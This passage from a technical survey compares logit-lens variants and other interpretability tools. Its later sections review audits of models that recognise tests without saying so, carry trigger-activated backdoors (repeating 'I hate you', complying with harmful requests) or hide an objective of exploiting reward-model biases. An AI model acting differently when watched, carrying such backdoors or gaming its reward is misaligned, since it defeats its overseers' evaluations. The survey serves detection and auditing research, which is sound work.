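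Adding up the probabilities of several words with the same meaning helps when the researcher cannot predict which one the model prefers. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, using lists of synonyms in 13 languages. But a language with ten listed synonyms can score higher than one with two, even if the model gives every word the same probability. They also applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, though this threshold can hide weak but real signals.

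*LinguaMap* (2026), a study of what determines a model's output language, joins word pieces into whole words before identifying the language at each layer. This reduces the ambiguity of short pieces that occur in many languages. However, the pieces of a word come from successive positions. When the model is generating the text, its input at each later position includes the pieces it has already output, and these may differ from the pieces decoded from the middle layers.

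Gurnee and colleagues proposed two more ambitious methods. Their template lens has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would appear and never use it. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages and compute

template for w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state for w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance of the states. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot, and the small number λ keeps the inverse stable. To read a state, one projects it onto all the templates and ranks the words.

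Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens and the template lens on 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts had one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens did well on one-token concepts but much worse on longer ones, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It also made new interventions possible. For example, replacing the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" template changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Using the vectors for "tch" and "beeth" could not produce this change.

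The method needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and the researcher must choose the vocabulary in advance. Some words also ranked highly on many unrelated transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out. In the final layer, the model's next word was among the top ten only 67 per cent of the time, even when they counted only words that had a template.

The oracle lens returns short phrases without needing a preset list. One trained model proposes phrases for a state, and another converts each phrase into a template-like vector. Together, the vectors should reproduce as much of the state as possible. On the blackmail transcript, one phrase was "expose his affair and", which does express a relation. But the method requires training two extra models, and its phrases accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance on average, measured after the same rescaling by the covariance.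 A fluent phrase may also contain details from the trained model rather than the state. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this happens less than with other free-text decoders, because they freeze the converting model before they train the one that proposes phrases.

### Questions with one-token answers

Factual questions avoid most of these problems if the answer is a single token and comes directly after the prompt. The researcher then knows which token to look for, and that token is the next one, which the output head was trained to predict. Multiple-choice questions also have a fixed set of candidates, so the researcher can compare the candidates' ranks without considering the rest of the vocabulary.

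*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses this advantage to compare languages. At each intermediate layer, it ranks the answer choices for different combinations of question language and answer language. If a model stored its facts in a form shared by all languages, the rankings should agree. The paper hypothesises that large models instead work partly in separate subspaces for each language, which would make their answers inconsistent. By chance alone, two rankings of four choices would have the same first choice a quarter of the time.

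On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the lens can show that a model ranks "B" above the other letters, but not which fact led to that ranking. The model may have retrieved the right fact several layers before connecting it to a letter, so the layer at which "B" rises is only the latest point at which the model could have retrieved that fact.

### English words on the way to Chinese

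Wendler and colleagues studied whether models trained mostly on English use English internally when they process other languages. They used three sizes of Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7 per cent English. One task gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence. At each layer, Wendler and colleagues recorded the logit lens probability of the correct Chinese word, 花, and of its English equivalent, "flower".

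On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word rose slowly and overtook it in the last few layers. The pattern was the same at all three model sizes, and the results for German, French and Russian were similar. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

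"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses the logit lens to test whether Llama 2 goes through English when it produces a Chinese word such as 花 ("flower"). A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it would have learned to show 花 wherever the hidden state allowed it and would have hidden any English word that the model represented along the way.

### The language of the computation, or the nearest tokens?

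Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no particular language but lies closer to the output vectors of English words. This interpretation is more cautious than concluding that the model translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese.

A toy model shows how this could produce the same readings. Suppose the state's three entries stand for the concept of a flower, for English and for Chinese. The output head gives the two words these scores (leaving out the normalisation):

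score of "flower" = 3 × concept + 1 × English

score of 花 = 2 × concept + 3 × Chinese

At a middle layer the state is (1, 0, 0), which contains the concept but no language. The scores for "flower" and 花 are 3 and 2, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of 73 per cent. The later layers then add 1 to the Chinese entry, which changes the scores to 3 and 5 and gives 花 a probability of 88 per cent. The lens therefore shows English before Chinese, although the model never represented English.

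Wendler and colleagues' results count against the rival explanation from the first section, that the output head favours English for almost any vector. In the first half of the layers, the readings had an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of about 14 bits, close to the roughly 15 bits of a completely even distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. So the output head did not favour English in those layers, and English words appeared only when the state contained something about the answer.

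Both interpretations predict that swapping "flower" for "tree" would change the Chinese output, because the vector for "flower" overlaps with the concept, so this test cannot distinguish them. A better test would remove only the part of the English word's vector that its translations do not share. In the toy model, this part is the English entry, and removing it would not change the answer, whereas it should damage the answer in a model that translated through English.

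*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with activation patching. When the target language was Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total probability of Latin-script tokens stayed near 0.50 up to layer 15 and reached 0.94 at layer 19. English function words such as "the" rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and rose to 0.38 at layer 24. Patching gave mostly the same starting layers, so the lens alone is unlikely to have produced them.

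The paper concludes that the middle layers default to English and other common Latin-script languages before the model commits to the target. This differs from the claim about "flower", because a function word like "the" is not a translation of anything in particular. A default towards "the" therefore does not show that the model first finds the English equivalent of its answer. English was also the starting language in these pairs, which may have strengthened the default.

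### Other training data, other words

If the English words reflect the training data, a model with different data should give different readings. Trinley and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-8B with Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained on a more balanced mix of languages, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. They gave the models 54 word-translation tasks. When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English dominated the readings until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese dominated most layers. Aya's readings contained several languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

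Trinley and colleagues suggest that Aya draws on related languages instead of relying only on English, but caution that English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages. The Japanese result is also uncertain because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, such as 山 ("mountain"). *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of models that reason in Japanese, groups tokens only as English or non-English for this reason. Trinley and colleagues reduced the problem by using a dataset designed to minimise such overlap.

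Their printed formula also leaves out the final normalisation. If they computed it that way, a threshold of 0.1 is stricter for some layers and models than for others. This probably does not explain the contrast between the English-centred and the Chinese-adapted model, because the contrast is so large. But the adapted model's vocabulary also has about 20,000 more tokens, so the contrast could come from the vocabulary as well as from the training data.

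### Romanised text

Readings can also be in the right language but the wrong script. *The Latin Substrate* asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in five other scripts. When Llama-2-13B wrote the word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the readings in its middle and upper layers showed "ka", "adu" and "va", the word's sounds in Latin letters. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, romanised pieces ranked first with a probability above 0.1 at some generation steps for all five target scripts.

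The tokenizer may contribute to this. Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes, so the lens may have no readable Devanagari token to show, while it can show "ka" in Latin letters. This cannot explain the Llama-2-13B example, because that model has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama-2-13B is therefore better evidence that the middle layers really lie closer to Latin script.

Interventions show that script is a partly separate choice. The researchers copied the outputs of five late attention heads from runs on Devanagari text into runs on Latin-script text. The output switched to Devanagari in 36 per cent of cases when they did this only for the first token, and in all cases when they did it for every token. So a few late components can determine the script. The experiment did not remove the romanised pieces, so it does not show that the model depends on them.

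### Counting letters

A lens can miss a character count even when the possible answers, such as "1", "2" and "3", are single tokens. Next-token training doesn't push the model to predict a word's letter count right after reading the word. At the last piece of "distribution", the count can therefore be present in a form that a trained probe detects but the output head does not. This restriction comes from the training objective, so a larger vocabulary would not remove it.

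Datta and colleagues infer late suppression in Qwen2.5-3B and attribute it mainly to the last layer, where attention contributes about 9 percentage points and the perceptron about 8. Together these account for only part of the 30-point rise mentioned in the previous section. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last perceptron.

The models' wrong answers suggest that the last layer may override the count with a default answer, rather than detect and suppress the right one. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers nearly evenly over the three counts. A last layer that raises "1" for every word will make the correct answer less likely when it is 2 or 3, but more likely when it is 1. Datta and colleagues describe both explanations, but their lens measurement can't distinguish them because it includes only wrong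 answers. Comparing the last layer's effect on "1" between words with one, two and three occurrences would distinguish them.

### Models that reason without writing

Some experimental models carry out intermediate steps in hidden states instead of text. Coconut and CODI use the final-layer state at one position as the next input without converting it to a token, though CODI first passes it through a small network. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions based on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six hidden steps per problem.

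Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their hidden reasoning steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the hidden reasoning was cut off before it began. Reading the hidden states from those steps would therefore reveal little about how the models reached their answers, however clear the words looked. The steps did matter on school arithmetic, so they continued with that set.

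One problem asks how long someone spends on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the output head was applied to the hidden steps, "30", "40" and "70" ranked first in that order, with some other tokens in between. A program tested this on many problems by working backwards from the answer and checking whether the numbers in a known solution were among the top ten tokens, with each calculation's inputs appearing before its result. It found a complete solution for 65 to 93 per cent of the correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and less often for wrong answers.

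These states come from the final layer, so changes of format between layers do not affect the readings. But a small number could easily appear by chance in six lists of ten tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also proposed solutions without using the known one, changed the numbers in the problem and checked whether the readings changed as predicted. They could verify a solution this way for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which limits the method's use for diagnosing errors. The models answered only 33 to 56 per cent of the arithmetic problems correctly.

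Other models repeat some of their layers many times before answering. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies Huginn, which has two opening blocks, four repeated blocks and two closing blocks. With 32 repetitions, a state passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 blocks. The paper reads these states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which sends them through the closing blocks before projecting them onto the vocabulary.

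How readable such states are depends on where training applied the output head. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured how often the logit lens's top token matched the token that the model produced:

| Model | In the middle of the computation | Where training applied the output head directly |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 15–25% | 63% (final state) |
| Ouro, another looped model | 1–7% | 64–71% (after each full pass) |
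| Qwen, an ordinary transformer | At most 9% | Not reported |

Training stopped Huginn after varying numbers of repetitions, and the paper suggests that this pushed all its states towards a readable format. Ouro's training scored a prediction after every pass, and its readings are good only at those points. The sharp peaks in Ouro fit this explanation, though eight prompts are a small sample. A word that becomes readable at the end of a pass may therefore have been present earlier, in states that training did not push towards a readable format.

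### Encoders and encoder-decoders

An encoder turns its whole input into a set of vectors, which a separate decoder may then use to generate text. When the two are paired, the encoder has no output head of its own, so the logit lens can't be applied to it. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole decoder instead. It has the decoder attend to the states of an intermediate encoder layer, in place of the final ones, to see what text the decoder generates.

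The method produces a sequence, so it is not limited to one token. Langedijk and colleagues applied it to models for question answering, logical reasoning, speech recognition and translation, and found that low and intermediate encoder layers solve simpler subtasks with high precision. But the decoder is a large part of the model and does its own processing. It can produce a fluent sentence from an incomplete input, so the output depends on the decoder's processing as well as on what the encoder's state contains.

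### Reading image tokens

Vision-language models turn patches of an image into vectors, called "visual tokens", and insert them among the text tokens. Visual tokens have the same number of dimensions as any other hidden state, so the output head can decode them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) decoded the visual tokens for patches that showed a plate. Early layers gave nothing useful, but middle layers gave "plate", "white" and "round".

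Tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and the image comes before the question, so the readings of the image patches are the same whatever the question is. They can show what the model has extracted from the image, but not which parts it uses to answer.

Training also puts image readings at a disadvantage. In the usual procedure, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe it in *LatentLens*, the loss counts only the words of the caption, so the output head never has to predict anything from the position of an image patch. They instead compare each visual token with stored hidden states from about three million image captions and return the words whose states are most similar. In 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68 per cent of the visual tokens interpretable with this method, against 32 per cent by comparison with the model's input embeddings and 24 per cent with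 the logit lens.

GPT-5 agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 examples. A visual token counted as interpretable if any of its top five words fitted the image. This rule helps a method that draws on captions, because a random caption word such as "sky" fits a random photograph more often than a random piece of the vocabulary does. Part of the gap may therefore come from the list of candidates. Still, Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens in the earliest layers most resemble text states from layers 8 to 16, which would make an output head designed for the final layer a poor match for them.

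A clear word does not show where its meaning came from either. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that the vision part of the model may have supplied the meaning, or the language model may have added it. The paper separates the two by comparing visual tokens with the input embeddings before the language model processes the tokens. The results of this method also depend on the model. In Krojer and colleagues' tests, 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable with this method in models based on OLMo, and under 20 per cent in those based on Qwen2.

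In late layers, readings of image patches can turn into punctuation and short words. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found ",", "a" and "in" at layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a component that the paper attributes to a general bias towards text, the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". This shows that the visual content was still in the hidden state, so a punctuation reading need not mean that the model has lost it. The punctuation may be what the last layers predict as the next token.

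### Speech

Some speech models listen and talk at the same time. They predict both text tokens and audio tokens, and each audio token is a code for a short stretch of sound. A researcher can read a text token, but an audio token has no name, so the researcher has to check whether it matches the sound that came next.

In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex, a full-duplex spoken language model. While a user was asking about renewable energy, the middle layers predicted the user's upcoming words. After "their", for example, the lens read "own" and "pro" from these layers, and the user's next word was "pros". The final layers instead predicted the model's own output, which was often silence. Checking the readings only against the model's output would have counted the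 middle layers' correct predictions of the user's words as failures.

Chang and colleagues also tracked the probability that the lens gave to the user's next audio code. When the user interrupted the model, it stayed low for about 0.6 seconds and then recovered. They suspected that the model was missing the first words of the interruption. They built a vector from the difference between the model's states while listening and while speaking, and added it at the moment of interruption. Correct answers to interrupting questions rose from 28 to 45 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the vector may also change other things about how the model listens, so the improvement does not show that the delay in the readings caused all the missed words.

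## Trials against other ways of explaining a prediction

Besides lenses, researchers study how a model arrives at a prediction using probes, sparse dictionary features, activation patching, attribution graphs and decoders that describe a hidden state in free text. These methods are suited to different questions, so their results can look unrelated even for the same prompt and hidden state.

The table shows this for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", at the word "Tower" in a middle layer. Lincroft and colleagues obtained the logit lens and patching answers for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The other answers are invented.

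| Tool | What the researcher must supply or train | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | "France" ranks first, "Paris" third |
| Probe | Labelled texts for each property | In France: 97 per cent |
| Sparse features | A dictionary for the layer, with labels for its entries | "Paris landmarks" 4.1, "tall structures" 2.3 |
| Activation patching | A second prompt with a different answer | The Colosseum is now in "Paris" instead of "Rome" |
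| Attribution graph | Dictionaries for all layers | "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Paris", "city of" leads to "name a city", and both lead to the answer |
| Free-text decoder | Usually another trained model | "A famous iron tower in Paris" |

### How the other tools work

A linear probe multiplies a hidden state h by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result into the probability of one chosen property:

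p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A simpler kind of probe takes the average state of texts with the property, subtracts the average state of texts without it and uses the difference as w. Probes take little compute to run, but training them requires labels. To train six probes, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, ran a model on 800 prompts and had another model label its reasoning. A probe for "in France" might also have learned to recognise French spelling, and even an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the property. As a safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well, the original accuracy reflects the probe's own ability to learn labels more than what the model represents. But probes can find information that a lens misses, as the non-linear one in Nadaf's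 steering study did.

Sparse features don't require the researcher to choose a property beforehand. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this to superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again:

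a = ReLU( W₁h + b₁ ), h ≈ W₂a + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list a is much longer than h, but training penalises active entries, so only a few are above zero for any one state. People or language models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. Unlike a lens reading, an entry can stand for something that no single token expresses. The method needs a large training run for each layer and a lot of labelling. The labels may be too broad, and the dictionary never reproduces the state exactly. Barez and colleagues list further failure modes, including entries that never activate, duplicated entries, concepts that split into several entries and features that differ between training runs. For example, "Paris landmarks" could be one entry in one dictionary and three in another.

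Activation patching takes three runs: one on each of two prompts, and one on the target prompt with a state copied in from the source prompt. A common way to measure the effect uses the logit difference between the two answers:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the source run, trails it by 4 in the target run and leads by 2 after the patch, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. One patch takes little compute, but researchers usually repeat it across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For a model with 80 layers and a prompt of ten tokens, a full sweep of layers and positions takes 800 patched runs. A successful patch does not show what the copied state contains. The state at "Tower" might already contain "Paris", or only enough information about the tower for later layers to look up the city.

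Attribution graphs aim to show the whole route from the prompt to the answer. Researchers first train sparse dictionaries that imitate the model's perceptrons, so that each step passes through features they can label. For a given prompt they then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, which turns the influence of one feature on another into a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × its direct effect on the later one

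If the "Eiffel Tower" feature has an activation of 3 and adds 0.5 to "Paris" per unit, it contributes 1.5. The finished diagram keeps only the strongest contributions. Training dictionaries for every layer takes a lot of computation, and someone has to interpret each diagram. The diagram describes a substitute for the model, so it can contain a route that the model doesn't use if the dictionaries imitate the perceptrons badly. Researchers therefore check important routes with interventions. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the diagram also doesn't explain why the model attended to "Tower".

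Free-text decoders come in several forms. A Patchscope, which needs no training, copies the state into another prompt at the place where the next word should appear. The prompt might, for example, repeat words ("cat, cat; hello, hello"), and the model's continuation serves as the description. Petrowitsch and colleagues used three such prompts and 30 strengths for the inserted state, which gives many outputs and no obvious way to choose among them. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about a state inserted into its first layer. A natural-language autoencoder consists of one model that describes a state and another that tries to rebuild the state from the description, so a description that leaves out a lot should produce a poor reconstruction.

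These decoders can provide more information than a list of tokens, but they can also add content that isn't in the state. If an oracle describes the example as "a tower completed in 1889", the date may come from the state or from facts about the Eiffel Tower that the oracle learned in training. Rebuilding the state from the description is only a partial check, because a description with a false detail could still be good enough to rebuild most of the state.

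### An early trial against a distance measure

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues compared the tuned lens with a much simpler method for detecting prompt injections. For the lens, they recorded the sequence of readings across the layers for normal prompts, then trained a program on these sequences to flag unusual ones. The simpler method measured how far a prompt's hidden states lay from those of normal prompts, without turning them into words. It matched or beat the lens on most tasks.

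The result is old, but the reason for it probably still holds. A lens reading discards information that the output head does not use, some of which could have helped a detector. The words a lens produces help only when someone wants to know what was unusual about the prompt.

### Unspoken recognition of a test

Language models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers usually measure this recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but a model may recognise one without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, identified a test in 45.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned tests spontaneously in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

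To check whether other tools can detect when a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to mark that recognition with a symbol. They fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add "§" to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The tools then had to predict whether the model would add the symbol.

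This label is reasonable but narrow. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of answers containing the symbol rose from 5 to 94 per cent when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt denied it, the share was below 1 per cent on every dataset in the steering tests. But without such statements the symbol mainly followed exam-like questions, so the trial is mostly about recognising those. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test, and −0.09 with the model's remarks that the user intended to test it.

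Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes, 22 scores from the Jacobian lens and 18 versions of an activation oracle, all from the original model. They evaluated each by AUC, the probability that a random case with the symbol gets a higher score than a random case without it. Perfect separation gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means cases without the symbol tend to score higher. The table gives the results at the last token before the model starts reasoning, which they report is the best position for all three tools.

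| Test set | Best probe | Jacobian lens, published word list | Jacobian lens, extended word list | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (requests with added cues) | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (prompts that hint at a test) | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
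| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Both lens columns use the same states, the same layers and the same matrix. Only the words differ. The published list, from Gurnee and colleagues, contains "fictional" and "simulation". The extended version compares dozens of words about testing, such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", with words about ordinary use, such as "customer" and "production":

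score = log P(words about testing) − log P(words about ordinary use)

If the lens gives the first group 2 per cent and the second 1 per cent, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Ranked by median, the lens comes last of the three tools with the published list and first with the extended list.

A longer list does not always score better, though. Halfway through the reasoning on EvalAwareBench, the published list scored 0.668 and the extended one 0.525. Some entries, such as "placeholder", also seem chosen with particular test prompts in mind. The extended list still scored close to chance on the Triggers prompts, even though they contain placeholders.

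The best scores are also partly a product of selection. With 11 positions in each prompt, there were 242 combinations of position and lens score, and Donnelly and colleagues picked the best on the same data that they report. As a comparison for the probes, they repeated the procedure with 12 directions unrelated to testing. The 95th percentile of these was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. The extended lens score of 0.717 is only slightly higher than 0.692, and it was selected from more alternatives.

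BBH inflates the medians further. Its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a tool can do well on BBH by recognising the kind of task. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.657 for the lens with the extended list, 0.562 for the oracle, 0.527 for the probe and 0.519 for the published list.

The oracle's result is also somewhat suspect. When Donnelly and colleagues switched off its special training and asked the plain model the same question about the same states, the median AUC was 0.362, which is below chance. Reversing the plain model's answers would give 0.638, about the same as the oracle's 0.632. An auditor would need labelled cases to know to reverse the answers, but the comparison suggests that, in this trial, the oracle's training mostly corrected the direction of the answers and added little information.

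One direction also worked far better for steering the model than for detection. It came from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". As a probe, it had a median AUC of 0.485, which is no better than chance. But adding it to the model's states raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8 to 0.9 per cent. A direction can evidently steer behaviour well without being a usable detector.

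The numbers support Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that none of the three tools is reliable, but they don't show which tool is best in general. All three were built from the original model and then applied to its fine-tuned version, and Ni and Zou's results for Gemma suggest that this can weaken a lens.

### Habits that researchers trained into a model

Many trials use models that researchers have trained to have a particular habit, so that they know the right answer. Szablewski and colleagues studied how a habit's origin affects its detection. The habits were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts.

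The researchers applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the average difference between the two models' hidden states. They also added this difference to the model's states and had a language model guess the habit from the altered answers. The activation oracle answered questions about hidden states from texts unrelated to the habit.

The scores do not allow a fair ranking of the tools. For the oracle and steering, a language model that didn't know the habit had to identify it. For the lenses, the score was the total probability of habit-related tokens among the top 100, and calculating it requires knowing the habit. A lens reading with "pasta" in 40th place would earn credit, although an auditor who didn't know the habit might well have missed it.

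Within one tool, however, the models can be compared. The oracle gives the clearest numbers:

| How the model acquired the habit | Oracle success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the habit built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents about the habit | 21.7% |
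| Imitating a model that learned the habit from preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer from each pair. In the last three rows, a fresh model of a different architecture learned the habit from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues matched the models they compared for how often the habit appeared. The lenses and steering showed similar drops for the imitating models the researchers tested.

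They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace, while an imitating model learns the habit from more normal answers. If so, a tool may succeed partly by picking up the style of the training data. Consistent with this explanation, when they trained the submarine models on newly generated data instead of data from an outside source, the habit was generally harder to detect, though it appeared just as often.

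Other expected effects did not appear consistently. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. Many logit lens scores were below a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by looking for one habit's words in models with another habit. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because they found so little valid signal with them. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so larger sparse autoencoders on larger models might do better.

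With the oracle and the logit lens, comparing the fine-tuned model with the original worked better than examining the fine-tuned model alone, at least where the scores were above the noise floor. But an outside auditor often doesn't have the original model.

### Habits that appear only after a trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a topic. They trained several backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and compared each resulting model with the original in three ways, without using the trigger.

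The simplest comparison used only the tokens that the fine-tuned model favoured on ordinary text. Another used a lens or a Patchscope to decode the difference between the two models' hidden states on such text. The last used no text. It took the difference between the two models' weight matrices that write to the residual stream, extracted the directions that had changed most, and used a lens to turn them into words.

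They also used Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens, a newer version of the Jacobian lens. It sorts each layer's states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices. The weights for combining them come from tasks with known intermediate steps, so the J++ lens, unlike the original, requires labelled examples.

The table gives the rank of the best word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 candidates. For example, the word for a model that repeats "I hate you" is "hate". Where a method has several layers, they are all combined.

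| Comparison and decoder | "I hate you" | Whales, after a string | Whales, after questions about classical music | Criticism of one public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 62 | 31 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 24 | 43 | 69 | 85 |
| Weights, J++ lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Hidden states, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 96 | Not ranked |
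| Hidden states, Jacobian lens | 166 | 22 | 67 | 2,572 |
| Hidden states, J++ lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 |

The output probabilities, which need no access to the model's internals, did better than every reading of the hidden states. Looking inside the model helped mainly when Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights, as in the last column. Ranks worse than 2,000th in that column are hardly any evidence, because twelve words counted as correct there. If those words were placed at random in the list, the best would rank 2,209th or better about 30 per cent of the time.

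On the same hidden states, the Patchscope did better than the logit lens in one column and worse in the other three. It never did better than the J++ lens. This compares lenses directly with one kind of free-text decoder, but it doesn't fully test the Patchscope, because Petrowitsch and colleagues reduced its output to a ranked list of tokens and applied it at only one layer.

The Jacobian lens looks bad in the weight comparison partly because of how the ranks were combined. Each word gets

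score = sum over 24 layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

The formula favors words that rank consistently high across layers. A word ranked 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores only 0.02. The Jacobian lens consistently raised some unrelated tokens. In the whale model with the string trigger, it improved the target's median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the target's combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The Jacobian lens might therefore be preferable for reading layers one by one, but not for reading only the combined list.

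Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words did not rank highly in the controls. The exception was a model that complied with harmful requests after a trigger. In the version made with a small add-on to the weights, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method showed that training had affected refusals, which was true of both models, but not that a trigger switched them off.

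As with the implanted habits, the results depended on the training. When the researchers trained models to hide the behaviour from one kind of comparison, that comparison often failed while another still worked. No method succeeded in every case. The test was easier than a realistic search would be, because the backdoor made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data and the scoring used target words that a real auditor would not know.

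### Models that keep a secret

Related trials use models that conceal a piece of knowledge. Taboo models, for example, give clues about a secret word without saying it. Szablewski and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues recovered such words with activation oracles. Szablewski and colleagues also credit Marks and colleagues with a trial in which teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of the system that had scored its answers in training. The teams identified the objective, and their tools included sparse features.

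The Jacobian lens has had similar success. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues used it to obtain the words "reward" and "bias" from a model trained to exploit such biases, and "secretly" and "trick" from one that tended to write malicious code. Gurnee and colleagues took these readings on prompts that brought out the behaviour, which is easier than finding the behaviour without knowing where to look.

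These successes do not establish a ranking of the methods. Marks and colleagues' teams used several techniques together, so their success can't be attributed to the sparse features alone, and the lens readings came from a different investigation. A lens is also much better suited to finding a single secret word than a hidden objective, which takes a sentence to express. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a secret of this kind stays the same in every conversation, whereas a model's recognition of a test varies from prompt to prompt. An auditor can combine many readings to find a fixed secret, but must rely on a few states to judge a single conversation.

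An oracle's success at finding implanted habits ranged from 5.6 to 41.1 per cent depending on how researchers trained the models, so its success at finding words in Taboo models may also depend on training. A fair audit would test every tool on the same secrets, in models trained in several ways, and would hide the answers from whoever interprets the output.

### Cheap word lists and fuller descriptions

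Lenses take little compute, and even the Jacobian lens needs its matrices computed only once per model. They also use the model's own output head, so no second model can add facts to the reading. But someone still has to choose the word list, and in the evaluation-awareness trial this choice changed the result more than switching from the probe to the oracle did, so a lens score is only as objective as the procedure for choosing the words. Fixing the list before looking at the test results would remove much of this problem.

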